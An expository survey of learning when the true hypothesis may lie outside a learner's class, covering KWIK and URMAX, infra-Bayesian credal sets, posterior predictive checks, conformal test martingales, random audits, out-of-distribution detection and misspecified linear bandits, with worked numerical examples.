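Halpern and colleagues prove that whether an algorithm can guarantee nearly optimal behavior depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + …. If the sum is finite and no single exploration is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee it, apart from some special cases. If the sum is infinite, their algorithm URMAX achieves it, because the chance that every exploration fails is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum so far, and this approaches zero as S grows. URMAX explores in each state until S is large enough, then treats the search there as finished. If the agent picks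 at random from 1,000 possible button combinations, each exploration has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular one, and about 3,000 explorations find it with 95% probability.

The same arithmetic applies to the reply to Stanford. Suppose we start with even odds that an undiscovered theory exists. With the discovery probabilities in the left-hand column, a long failed search makes its existence very unlikely. With those in the right-hand column, even an endless failed search only lowers the probability from one half to one third.

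The agent needs to know D, but not which actions are missing or how many. Halpern and colleagues also assume that more missing actions never make it harder to find one, and they show what can happen otherwise. If D(j, t) = 1/(t + j), an agent that has explored 100 times without success can't tell whether there are no actions left to find or 900, because with 900 left, all 100 attempts would fail 90% of the time. An upper limit on the number of actions would solve this, but the agent would need to know that limit in advance. D is easy to work out when the designers understand a finite set of possible actions, such as the control settings of a helicopter, but nobody knows D for finding a new scientific theory. The model also assumes that exploring never changes the state, so a failed search may waste time but can't do any damage.

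### Sets of distributions

The catch-all left the coin learner with a range of predictions instead of one. Some theorists start with such ranges. Imagine an urn of 100 red and black balls, of which at most 25 are red. A Bayesian has to settle on one probability of drawing red, perhaps 12.5%. The alternative is to use all the distributions in which that probability is between 0 and 25%. A set of this kind is called a credal set if it is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), Isaac Levi introduced the term, and Peter Walley developed a general theory of such sets. Uncertainty that a person doesn't reduce to a single probability is often called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

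A set of distributions gives a bet a range of expected values, so the agent needs a rule for choosing. The usual rule is to pick the option with the highest worst-case expected value. A bet that pays $1 on black is worth at least 75 cents, while the same bet on red may be worth nothing, so the agent bets on black.

Kosoy and a researcher who writes as Diffractor developed this into a theory of learning called infra-Bayesianism, in which each hypothesis is a set of distributions instead of a single one. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor uses the name Murphy for whatever force picks the worst distribution in the set.

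### Omega's two questions

A thought experiment about two bettors, Bob and Ingrid, shows the difference this makes. Two yes-or-no questions, A and B, have independent answers, each equally likely to be yes or no. An agent called Omega chooses which question to ask. The bettor may bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega is very good at predicting both the answers and the bets.

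Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice of question is unrelated to whether his bet will be right. He expects to win half the time, so each bet seems to be worth 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, or five cents. Suppose that he plans to bet yes on either question. Omega can then choose as follows:

| Answer to A | Answer to B | Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | A | wins $1.10 |
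| yes | no | B | loses $1 |
| no | yes | A | loses $1 |
| no | no | A | loses $1 |

Each row has a probability of 1/4, so the bet is really worth (1/4) × 1.1 − (3/4) × 1 = −0.475, and Bob loses an average of 47.5 cents each time. The same happens with any other plan, because he is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask one that he will get wrong.

Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. She agrees that each answer has an even chance of being yes, but she doesn't commit to any view of how Omega chooses. Her credal set therefore contains every distribution with those chances, including the one in the table. Whatever she plans to bet, some distribution in the set gives it an expected value of −0.475. Declining is worth 0 under every distribution in the set, so she declines.

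A Bayesian could also decline if his hypotheses included an Omega that picks the questions he will get wrong. But he would then have to model an agent that models him, which runs into the self-reference problem. Ingrid avoids this because she doesn't need to model Omega. Making fewer assumptions protects her, but only if she drops the right ones. If her set contained only distributions in which Omega tosses a coin to choose the question, every bet would have a worst-case value of five cents, and she would bet and lose like Bob.

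Ingrid's caution also has a drawback. If Omega really does toss a coin, she gives up five cents every time she declines. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a starker case in a game with two slot-machine arms, where the agent knows only certain limits on how often each arm pays. Arm 2 has the better worst case, so the infra-Bayesian agent chooses it and doesn't switch even if arm 1 keeps paying more. The paper defends this as correct, and it is if the payout rates can change at any moment within the limits, because past payouts are then no guide to future ones. Someone who believed that the rates were fairly stable would see it as a refusal to learn. In the worst case, the agent did have lower regret than the classical agent, meaning that its reward fell less far short of the best possible. The paper also includes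 a game in which the infra-Bayesian agent does learn.

Learning from evidence is trickier with a set than with a single distribution. In one of Diffractor's examples, an agent sees a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two payment rules applies:

- Under one rule, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- Under the other, it gets 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

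Before the flip, the best plan is to say "tails" whatever happens, which earns at least 0.5 on average. Saying "heads" when the coin lands heads would lower that minimum to 0.25. But if the coin lands heads and the agent considers only what can still happen, each answer gets 1 under one rule and 0 under the other. The answers then look equally good, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow the plan. To stay consistent, it has to keep track of what it would have earned under each rule if the coin had landed tails. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses include this number along with the probabilities.

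### What the truth must still satisfy

A set of distributions can correctly describe a world that no single distribution in the learner's class describes. Suppose every second bit of an endless sequence is 0, and the bits in between come from a process too complicated for the learner to compute. Any complete hypothesis the learner can store has to give probabilities for the complicated bits, and will get them wrong. The partial hypothesis "every second bit is 0", which is the set of all distributions with that property, is true and takes only one line to write down.

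Partial hypotheses can also concern the results of actions. In one family of models in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), a hypothesis recommends one action in each situation. For that action, it predicts only a lower bound on the average of a certain quantity, which includes the reward. It predicts nothing about the other actions. An agent could hold a true hypothesis of this kind about driving to work while knowing very little about the city.

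*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) proves a counterpart of the Blackwell–Dubins merging-of-opinions theorem for sequences. Given a countable list of partial hypotheses, some forecasting method eventually conforms to every hypothesis on the list that the true process satisfies. In the example, its forecasts come to treat every second bit as 0. The forecasts converge in a weaker sense than in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, and the hypothesis about every second bit guarantees nothing about the bits in between.

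In control problems too, the learner has to meet a lower standard. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* compares the learner with an agent that knows the true partial hypothesis but not which of the permitted distributions an adversary will pick. If the hypothesis guarantees an average reward of 0.7, a learner that earns 0.7 meets this standard, even if the environment would allow 0.9. The paper notes that this is easier than competing with the best hypothesis in hindsight.

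These guarantees still need the truth to satisfy at least one hypothesis on the list. If every thousandth bit in the sequence is a 1 where the partial hypothesis requires a 0, the hypothesis is false and Kosoy's theorem no longer applies to it. This requirement is much weaker than ordinary realizability, because the learner only has to be right about some regularity, not everything. A designer can always meet it by adding the set of all distributions to the list, since every world satisfies that hypothesis. But every forecast also conforms to the set of all distributions, so if it is the only true hypothesis on the list, the guarantee doesn't constrain the forecasts.

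## Can a learner discover that its class is wrong?

A false hypothesis class would do much less harm if the learner could find out that it was false. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 MIRI research agenda, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues write that an ideal learner would notice "patterns that none of its hypotheses can model well" and flag the affected predictions, perhaps by outputting ⊥. Several existing methods can give such warnings, but each detects only certain failures and relies on its own assumptions.

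### Running out of hypotheses

The simplest sign that the class is wrong is an empty version space. Li and colleagues point out that if the enumeration algorithm has no hypotheses left, the target function was never in the class. This is a proof when the labels contain no noise, and a single label can be enough to eliminate the last hypotheses. In their example of lines and distance functions, the surviving line gives 5/3 at x = 1 and the surviving distance function gives 3, so a label of 7 there would contradict both.

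To discover that its class is wrong, a learner has to see a label that contradicts every hypothesis it has left, but under KWIK's rules it gets no label when those hypotheses agree. The agent in the navigation problem does see the cost of every edge it crosses, even if it had already inferred that cost. For example, it inferred that the edge [0, 1, 1] costs 2. If it crossed that edge and observed a cost of 5, no set of weights would fit its observations. But the edge is on the bottom route, and the agent has also inferred that this route has a high cost, so it has no reason to take it.

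A larger class is also harder to refute. If the labels at three rising doses are 0, 1 and 0, no threshold fits them. A rule of the form "helps from dose a to dose b" does fit, and refuting the class of all such rules would take labels of 1, 0 and 1. The class of all functions can be refuted only if the same dose gets two different labels. A designer who enlarges the class to prevent confident errors therefore also makes it harder for the learner to discover that the class is wrong.

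If the hypotheses give probabilities, the version space may never become empty. The hypothesis that a coin has a 0.6 chance of heads allows a hundred tails in a row, so no run of flips strictly contradicts it. The learner needs a statistical test to judge whether its class is wrong.

### Checking the fit

Bayesian statisticians often use a posterior predictive check, which compares the real data with data that the fitted model would produce:

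1. Draw a hypothesis at random from the posterior and use it to simulate a data set as large as the real one.
2. Repeat this many times, and compute some chosen statistic for each simulated data set.
3. See whether the same statistic for the real data would be unusual among the simulated ones.

This check would have detected the error in the class that contained only two coins, with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. The learner saw 45 heads in 100 flips, and fewer than 1 in 500 of the runs simulated from its posterior have 45 or fewer.

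Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that checking and revising models is crucial to good Bayesian work but falls outside Bayesian confirmation theory. A check can count against every hypothesis in the model at once, which Bayes' rule can't do. They complain that researchers who equate learning with updating tend to compare models without checking them, and that some theorists have discouraged checks. According to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Gelman's approach draws on Karl Popper's view that science advances by trying to refute its theories, though Gelman admits the philosophy is underdeveloped.

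A posterior predictive check can miss a failure that doesn't affect the chosen statistic. Suppose a learner that considers every possible coin bias sees 100 strictly alternating flips. A statistician who counts heads will find nothing wrong, but one who counts switches between heads and tails will find 99, where a fair coin gives about 50, and will reject the model. So the statistician has to suspect roughly where the model might fail, which is easier than thinking of the right model but takes some of the same imagination. A failed check also doesn't supply the missing hypothesis.

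Goodness-of-fit tests compare observed frequencies with predicted ones, and some can detect any difference, given enough data. If a learner predicts heads 60% of the time and the true rate is 45%, the gap reaches two standard errors after about 43 flips. If the true rate is 59%, that takes about 9,600 flips.

Testing for every possible difference becomes impractical with many variables. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, consider testing whether all combinations of n binary digits are equally likely as inputs. A test that must detect any event whose probability is off by more than ε needs on the order of 2^(n/2)/ε² samples. For 100 digits, the factor 2^(n/2) alone is more than a thousand trillion.

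### Betting against a stable source

Other tests look for changes in the source of the data. Much of learning theory assumes that observations are independent draws from one unknown distribution. A closely related assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the observations is equally probable. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, reviews ways to test both assumptions while the data are still arriving. These use conformal test martingales, which work like a gambler who bets against exchangeability:

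1. Give each new observation a score for how odd it looks compared with the others.
2. Convert the score into a p-value, which is roughly the share of observations so far that are at least as odd.
3. Start with a capital of 1 and bet on each p-value before it appears, at odds that would be fair if all values between 0 and 1 were equally likely.
4. Raise the alarm if the capital reaches some limit, such as 100.

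If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed, a result that *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits to a 2002 paper by Vovk. The bets are then fair, so by an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The bound holds however long the run is, so the gambler can check for an alarm after every observation.

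Suppose the gambler's capital grows by half whenever the p-value is below 0.5 and falls by half otherwise. If the source changes so that 90% of new p-values fall below 0.5, the capital typically grows by about 34% per observation and passes 100 after about 16 observations. While the source stays the same, the capital typically shrinks by about 13% per observation, so less than a millionth of it is left after 100 observations. The gambler would then take much longer to notice a change.

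*Retrain or not retrain* (2021), which uses these martingales to detect changes in the data, reports this steady loss for every martingale it constructs. One remedy Vovk describes is a version of the standard CUSUM procedure, which in effect measures how far the capital has risen since its lowest point. Such procedures limit how often false alarms occur, but they no longer keep the chance of ever having one below 1%.

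The gambler bets on p-values instead of the data themselves because a bet on heads that is fair for one coin is unfair for a coin with another bias, and the gambler doesn't know the bias. *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that if the gambler sees all the data, the only capital process that is fair under exchangeability is a constant one. The p-values leave out enough information to make real bets possible. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) describes Vovk's method as especially powerful for sudden changes in the source. Its own alternatives focus on data in which each observation depends on the one before, as in the alternating flips.

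A conformal test martingale checks whether the source is stable, not whether the class contains the truth. Suppose a clinic prescribes doses at random from a fixed range that extends above 9.5 and records every outcome. No threshold describes the drug, but the data are exchangeable, so the test is no more likely to raise an alarm than if the class were right. If the clinic starts to treat heavier patients with larger doses, the test may raise an alarm even if the class is right.

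The test also depends on where its scores come from. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines systems that keep adapting while in use and monitor themselves with their own scores. When such a system adapts, its scoring changes too, so the scores may stop being exchangeable even if the data still are. Without exchangeable scores, the limit on false alarms no longer applies.

### Auditing confident answers

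A more direct method is to get labels for the learner's confident answers, which KWIK does not provide. Suppose an auditor checks each confident answer with probability q, independently of the others. The probability that the first error the auditor finds is the learner's k-th confident error is (1 − q)^(k−1) × q, so the average value of k is 1/q.

| Share audited | First audited error, on average | Errors needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
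|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100th | 299 |
| 10% | 10th | 29 |
| 50% | 2nd | 5 |
| 100% | 1st | 1 |

With 1% auditing, an average of 99 errors go unnoticed before the first discovery, and there is a 37% chance that the first 100 all go unnoticed. These figures don't depend on how common errors are, but the time until the first discovery does. If one confident answer in a thousand is wrong, the audit finds its first error after about 100,000 answers on average.

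For the threshold learner, a single audited error at dose 10 would prove that the class was wrong. Audits are more general than a predictive check because they need no theory of how the class might fail. They do require unpredictable random selection and an auditor who can recognize an error. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a novel-writing system that might plagiarize in a way that is hard for a human to spot. If auditors check 1% of cases and recognize only half the errors they check, the first error they catch is, on average, the 200th that the system makes.

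A clean record also supports only a limited conclusion. After 300 audits without an error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, but only for answers like those in the sample. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean audits.

Audits work badly when a single error would be catastrophic. With 1% auditing, there is a 99% chance that nobody checks the first error. Even checking every answer is too late if the learner has already acted on it. Checking beforehand can prevent the harm, but to catch every error the auditor would have to approve every answer, and the learner would save nobody any work. Auditors could concentrate on high-stakes answers if they can recognize them in advance. Taylor and colleagues have much stricter guarantees in mind, such as a guarantee that the system makes no significant mistakes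 after a certain period.

### Two worlds with the same past

These tests cannot distinguish between worlds that differ only at doses nobody has taken, however much the tests are improved. Suppose that in world A the drug helps at every dose from 8 upward, while in world B it helps only from 8 to 9.5, and that nobody has yet taken more than 9.

1. Both worlds have produced the same data.
2. A test of past data has nothing else to work with, so it gives the same result in both worlds. If it involves chance, it raises an alarm with the same probability, a, in both.
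3. In world B, a is the chance of detecting that the class of thresholds is wrong. In world A, where the class is right, a is the chance of a false alarm.

A test that gave an alarm 99% of the time in world B would therefore also give a false alarm 99% of the time in world A. More data help only if they come from doses where the worlds differ.

The learner also receives the next input before it answers. A dose of 10 is larger than any dose so far, so a detector that compares inputs can flag it as strange without any information about its label. Such a detector could have stopped the threshold learner.

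But the input may look familiar while its label has changed. Suppose the manufacturer doubles the concentration of the drug without changing the packaging. A dose of 8.5, which the learner has seen many times, then harms a patient. The learner can't detect the change by comparing inputs. It would need to see outcomes, or the input would have to include the concentration. An adversary can also cause this deliberately. Taylor and colleagues imagine an army that uses a classifier to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The Soviets then learn of it and start to disguise their tanks.

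Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) turn this argument into a theorem in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*. Their learner gets labeled training examples and unlabeled test inputs, and may reject the test inputs if they look too different from the training inputs. Consider two worlds in which the training and test inputs have the same distribution. In the first, the test inputs also follow the same labeling rule as the training inputs, while in the second, every test label is reversed. The learner gets the same data in both worlds, so it must behave the same way. If it accepts and is 99% accurate in the first world, it is 1% accurate in the second. Klivans and colleagues call the construction contrived because its training data don't provide enough information about the test labels for any learning to succeed.

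The two-worlds argument applies to every prediction from experience, so it is no reason to give up on detectors in particular. It does mean that any detector must assume something about which worlds are possible.

### When can a detector learn what is novel?

In out-of-distribution detection, a system trains only on familiar data and must later tell familiar inputs from novel ones. For example, a classifier trained on animal photographs should flag an X-ray. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a detector can learn to do this for many possible kinds of novel data, with an error that approaches the lowest in its hypothesis class as the training set grows.

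*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that a learner can't learn to detect novel data if that data may come from anywhere. The main obstacle is that familiar and novel sources can produce the same input. The best response to that input then depends on which source produces it more often, but the training data contain nothing about the novel source.

Ruling out overlap is not enough either. Fang and colleagues prove that, without overlap, learning is possible for detectors built from fully connected neural networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy this condition because their pixels can be set in only finitely many ways. But in the finite case, an algorithm can meet the definition by flagging everything that was not in the training set, as the memorization algorithm does. This would not be useful for images, because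 no training set could cover enough of the possible ones.

Fang and colleagues get more encouraging results by restricting the possibilities further. If there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions and the inputs lie in a bounded region, a detector can learn if and only if its class meets a compatibility condition. This condition requires that, for each familiar distribution, a single hypothesis does nearly as well as possible on both the familiar data and every kind of novel data that might accompany them. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

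Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, used a weaker standard, under which the number of examples a detector needs may depend on the unknown distributions. They still found that a lack of overlap is not sufficient, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. If half of all inputs are novel, no method can guarantee an error rate below 25% on that assumption alone. Stronger assumptions give better results:

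| What the designer assumes | Can a detector learn? |
|---|---|
| Familiar and novel inputs never overlap | No |
| A known minimum distance separates them | Yes |
| They never overlap, and the density of one of them varies smoothly within known limits | Yes |
| They never overlap, and familiar inputs occupy a region without holes or dents | Not with two or more variables |
| The same, and familiar inputs also have a probability density | Yes, but no fixed number of examples is enough for every case |

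Their basic procedure closely resembles the unanimity rule. It considers every pair of familiar and novel distributions that could have produced the training data, and accepts an input only if the input is not novel under any pair. For example, with a known minimum distance of 0.5, it can safely accept everything within 0.5 of a training example.

The procedure never accepts a novel input if the true pair of distributions is among those it covers. This condition is realizability applied to the detector. If the real distance between familiar and novel inputs is 0.1 and the designer assumed 0.5, the detector will accept some novel inputs with full confidence. The training data can't expose this mistake, because they contain no novel inputs. Because the detector checks only inputs, it also doesn't protect against the change in the drug's concentration.

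### Testing only what the learner needs

The full test of 100-digit inputs was hopeless because it looked for every possible difference, but a learner may not need all of that. Many agnostic learning algorithms are fast only if the inputs follow a particular distribution, such as the normal distribution. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proposed pairing each learner with a tester for this assumption, and set two conditions:

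- Composability: it must be unlikely that the tester accepts the data and the learner then misses its guarantee.
- Completeness: if the assumption holds, the tester must probably accept.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan built such a tester-learner pair for halfspaces, which are rules that split the inputs with a flat boundary. The tester compares the data's averages, variances and other low-order statistics with those of a normal distribution. Data that pass may still differ from a normal distribution in other ways, but they proved that the learner's accuracy guarantee still holds. For a fixed accuracy, the running time grows polynomially with the number of variables, n.

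For some other classes, such as convex sets (regions without holes or dents), testing is much harder than learning. A known algorithm learns convex sets in time exponential in roughly the square root of n, but any tester and learner together need time exponential in n.

The tester checks the distribution of the inputs. The guarantee still assumes that all examples, including future ones, are independent draws from the same source. The guarantee doesn't need realizability, because the learning is agnostic. A learner with a poor class can therefore pass the test, meet its guarantee and still make many errors.

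Klivans and colleagues extended the idea to test inputs that may come from a different distribution than the training inputs. Their learner either rejects the whole test set or accepts it and outputs a classifier, and it must accept with high probability if the two distributions are the same. One of their methods compares low-order statistics of the two sets. Another finds the region where rules nearly as good as the learner's own disagree, and rejects if too many test inputs fall there.

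These methods assume nothing about the test inputs, but the realizable version assumes that one rule in the class correctly labels both the training and the test data. That excludes the drug whose concentration changed, since no single rule can label a dose of 8.5 both helpful and harmful. The test checks whether the inputs have moved somewhere the training data don't cover, and assumes that the labeling rule has stayed the same.

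*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert a learner that rejects whole test sets into one that rejects individual inputs, without much extra computation. When the original learner rejects a test set, it has distinguished that set from the training set, so it can help find regions that contain far more test inputs than training inputs. The new learner rejects inputs from those regions and answers elsewhere.

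The conversion also shows that, without assumptions about the training inputs, both tasks are probably intractable even for halfspaces. Klivans, Patel and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the learner request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the test set. Their proofs also assume that the true rule is in the class.

An agnostic version replaces realizability with a number, λ, which is the smallest sum of training and test error rates for any single rule in the class. It is zero if one rule is right about everything, and 1 if every label is reversed between training and test. Klivans and colleagues prove that the learner's error bound must grow in proportion to λ. In one of their general theorems the bound is 32λ plus a small term, so even a λ of 1% allows an error rate of 32%. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks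 and to predicting numbers, and its guarantees also depend on λ.

An earlier bound was the sum of the lowest training error in the class, a measurable difference between the two sets of inputs, and λ. In *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Stavropoulos (2026) shows that the bound for a suitably trained classifier doesn't need the training-error term. If λ is 12%, the lowest training error is 5% and the inputs don't differ measurably, the bound falls from 17% to about 12%.

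A learner can compute every part of the new bound except λ. Stavropoulos notes that it is generally impossible to estimate λ without labels for test inputs, so anyone who wants evidence that λ is small must get some of those labels, as an auditor would.

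## What can still be guaranteed without realizability?

Li and colleagues ended their 2008 paper on KWIK with the open problem of how the framework could work if the target function may lie outside the hypothesis class. They thought this mattered especially for real data. Every answer researchers have found since then requires giving something up, usually either exact predictions or the promise never to make a mistake.

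### Accuracy up to a known error

*Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) gives the most direct answer. It allows every hypothesis in H to be false. In its setting, according to *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021), the learner knows a number Δ such that some hypothesis lies within Δ of the target g. The learner still abstains only a limited number of times, but its predictions may be wrong by slightly more than 2Δ.

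A modified enumeration algorithm shows where the factor of 2 comes from. Suppose that H is finite, the labels contain no noise, and some hypothesis h° is within Δ of g on every input. For each input, the learner does the following:

1. Compute the outputs of all the surviving hypotheses. If the highest and lowest are at most 2Δ apart, predict the midpoint between them.
2. Otherwise output ⊥, receive the label, and delete every hypothesis whose output was more than Δ away from it.

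The algorithm never deletes h°, because every label is within Δ of h°'s output. When the learner predicts, the midpoint is within Δ of h°(x), which is within Δ of the truth, so the prediction is off by at most 2Δ. When it abstains, two outputs are more than 2Δ apart. No label can be within Δ of both, so the algorithm deletes at least one hypothesis, and the learner still abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

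This proof has the same structure as the original, with h° in place of h\*. The learner no longer needs the truth to be in its class, but it needs a correct value for Δ. If the designer sets Δ too low, the algorithm may delete h°, and the remaining hypotheses may agree on a prediction far from the truth. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (2024) notes that the misspecification error is unknown in complex real-world problems.

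The guarantee is also useful only for predicting quantities, such as costs or probabilities. If the labels are 0 and 1, a hypothesis that gives one wrong label is off by 1 on that input, so Δ must be at least 1. A guarantee of being within 2 of the truth then rules out neither label. For the drug that helps only at doses from 8 to 9.5, a learner that considers only thresholds would therefore get no useful guarantee from agnostic KWIK.

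Szita and Szepesvári were mainly interested in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. Many such agents learn a model of their environment and plan with it, using outputs of ⊥ to identify which parts they still have to explore. They proved that an efficient agnostic KWIK learner still gives an efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm. But the errors can add up over a plan. In the navigation problem, the top route has six edges and costs 12, while the middle route has five and costs 13. If the estimate for each edge can be off by 2Δ, the totals can be off by 12Δ and 10Δ, so the agent could choose the wrong route if Δ is more than 1/22, or about 0.045.

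### A slightly wrong linear model

Szita and Szepesvári also found that agnostic KWIK learning can be much slower than ordinary KWIK learning, even for simple problems. For example, if the target is exactly linear with d weights and there is no noise, a KWIK learner abstains at most d times, but a small departure from linearity can make that number grow exponentially with d.

The argument comes from *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019). *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) gives a simpler version. A learner has to find a good action among k actions. It knows d numbers, called features, for each action, and it sees the reward of each action it tries.

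1. In a space with many dimensions, there is room for far more than d directions that are almost at right angles to one another. If d is at least 8 ln(k)/ε², one can find k lists of length 1 such that the product of any two (multiply them entry by entry and add up) is between −ε and ε.
2. Give each action one of these lists. One secret action pays 1, and all the others pay 0.
3. Use the secret action's own list as the weights of a linear function. This function gives 1 for the secret action and something between −ε and ε for every other action, so a linear model is never off by more than ε.
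4. If the learner tries an action and gets 0, the secret action could still be any of those it has not tried. On average, it needs (k + 1)/2 attempts to find the right one.

This is the combination lock again, except that a linear model is now almost correct. If Δ is 0.2, an agnostic KWIK learner's predictions may be off by about 0.4. The environment can present the same k lists one after another, each labeled 0. Before seeing each label, the learner can't rule out that this list is the one labeled 1. No prediction is within 0.4 of both 0 and 1, so the learner must abstain every time. With 4,000 weights, the environment can present about 485 million lists, whereas a learner with an exactly linear target would abstain at most 4,000 times.

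Lattimore and colleagues also proved that a less demanding learner can avoid this cost. Their method tries a small set of actions, chosen so that their features cover all directions well, and fits a linear function to the rewards. It guarantees an action whose reward is within about 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. For 1,000 features, their two results give the following figures:

| How close to the best reward | Actions the learner has to try |
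|---|---|
| Within 2ε | About 18 trillion or more on average, for some sets of features |
| Within 92ε | At most about 7,750, for any set of features |

The second figure does not depend on the number of actions. But if ε is 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, being within 92ε of the best reward means being within 0.92 of it, which is almost no guarantee. With only 100 features, the formula behind the first figure gives a minimum of 11 attempts, so the exponential growth in attempts matters mainly in high dimensions.

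A designer can try to reduce ε by adding features, but the guaranteed error also grows with the square root of the number of features. Quadrupling the number of features improves the guarantee only if it cuts ε by more than half. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) lists personalized health care and online advertising as areas where designers have many potential features and no clear evidence about which ones are relevant.

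Planning over many steps makes the problem worse. Du and colleagues consider an agent that plans H steps ahead and can approximate the long-run value of every action with a linear function of d features. Once the approximation error is on the order of √(H/d), the agent may need exponentially many trial runs in H to find a nearly optimal policy, even if it knows how every action changes its situation and only the rewards are unknown. They also prove an exponential lower bound for a case in which a linear rule picks the best action in every state, with a clear margin. So the agent may be unable to find the best policy in a reasonable time even if the class contains it.

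Lattimore and colleagues show that an agent can find a policy whose shortfall is on the order of ε√d/(1 − γ)² if it has a simulator that it can start in any state. Here d is the number of features and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. With 100 features and γ = 0.9, the shortfall is about 1,000ε, ignoring constants. If each reward is at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so the guarantee is empty once ε reaches 0.01.

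Ordinary supervised learning doesn't have this problem when test inputs come from the same source as the training inputs. Lattimore and colleagues note that the average squared error after n examples is then on the order of d/n + ε², where the model's own error, ε, isn't multiplied by anything that grows with d. This average can stay low even if the model is badly wrong about a few inputs. But an agent that picks the action with the highest predicted reward may pick one of those inputs because the model overestimates its reward, and KWIK's adversarial environment can also choose them.

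A large error in the model can be harmless if it doesn't change the decision. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) gives an example with two slot-machine arms and a model that, in effect, assumes arm 1 always pays three times as much as arm 2. The arms really pay 20 and 18. The model's best estimates are 28.5 and 9.5, each off by 8.5, even though the real payoffs differ by only 2. Yet the model correctly ranks arm 1 first, so an agent that follows it loses nothing. Similarly, the threshold at 8 was harmless for doses up to 9.5.

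### Allowing some mistakes

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, relax realizability for yes-or-no questions by assuming that the target differs from some hypothesis in H on at most l inputs. Their learner sees the label after every round, whether it predicts or abstains. They prove that even for some finite classes, any learner that abstains only finitely many times can be forced to make at least l mistakes.

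For example, suppose a bank's only hypothesis is that every payment is honest, but in fact up to l payments are dishonest.

1. Whenever the learner abstains, the environment makes the payment honest. The learner can abstain only finitely many times, so it eventually has to answer.
2. If it answers "honest", the environment makes that payment one of the frauds. If it answers "fraud", the environment makes the payment honest. The learner is wrong either way.
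3. The environment can continue in this way until it has used up all l frauds, which takes at least l mistakes.

A learner can therefore meet both of KWIK's requirements, no errors and a limited number of abstentions, only if l is zero. For some infinite classes, the minimum is l + d mistakes, where d is the number of mistakes an adversary could force in the realizable case on a learner that cannot abstain.

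Gangrade and colleagues drop the limit on abstentions instead. One of their examples is a smart speaker whose small built-in model can handle only easy requests. The speaker can send a hard request to a larger model on a server, which uses battery power and time. Sending the request counts as abstaining, and the server's answer is the label, so the speaker gets a label only when it abstains, as in KWIK. The small model can never handle every request, so the speaker may need to abstain for as long as it is in use.

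In this setting, the rules in the class may themselves output ⊥. Gangrade and colleagues compare the learner with the best error-free rule, meaning the one that makes no mistakes and abstains least often on the inputs that actually arrive. Such a rule always exists, because the class includes a rule that abstains on everything. Their algorithm keeps all the rules that it has not yet seen make a mistake and treats each input as follows:

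1. If all the surviving rules give the same output, give that output.
2. Otherwise, abstain with a small probability p, see the label, and delete every rule that gave a wrong answer.
3. In the remaining cases, predict a label that one of the surviving rules gives.

The rule that always abstains never makes a mistake, so it is never deleted. The remaining rules can then never all agree on a label, so the learner never stops collecting labels, which is how it avoids the trap at dose 10. If the designer adds rules of the form "0 below dose s, 1 from s to a, and ⊥ above a", the learner may at first predict that a dose of 10 helps. But sooner or later it abstains at random on such a dose, sees a label of 0 and deletes every rule that gave 1. The best error-free rule in this example answers up to dose 9.5 and abstains above it.

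These random abstentions work like audits, except that the check comes before the learner answers. On average, a faulty rule makes at most 1/p mistakes before an abstention exposes it. With 100 rules and p = 1%, the learner should make no more than about 10,000 mistakes, however long it runs. Over ten million requests, that is at most about one mistake per thousand, and the random checks add at most about 100,000 abstentions to the number made by the best error-free rule. Lowering p reduces the extra abstentions but allows more mistakes.

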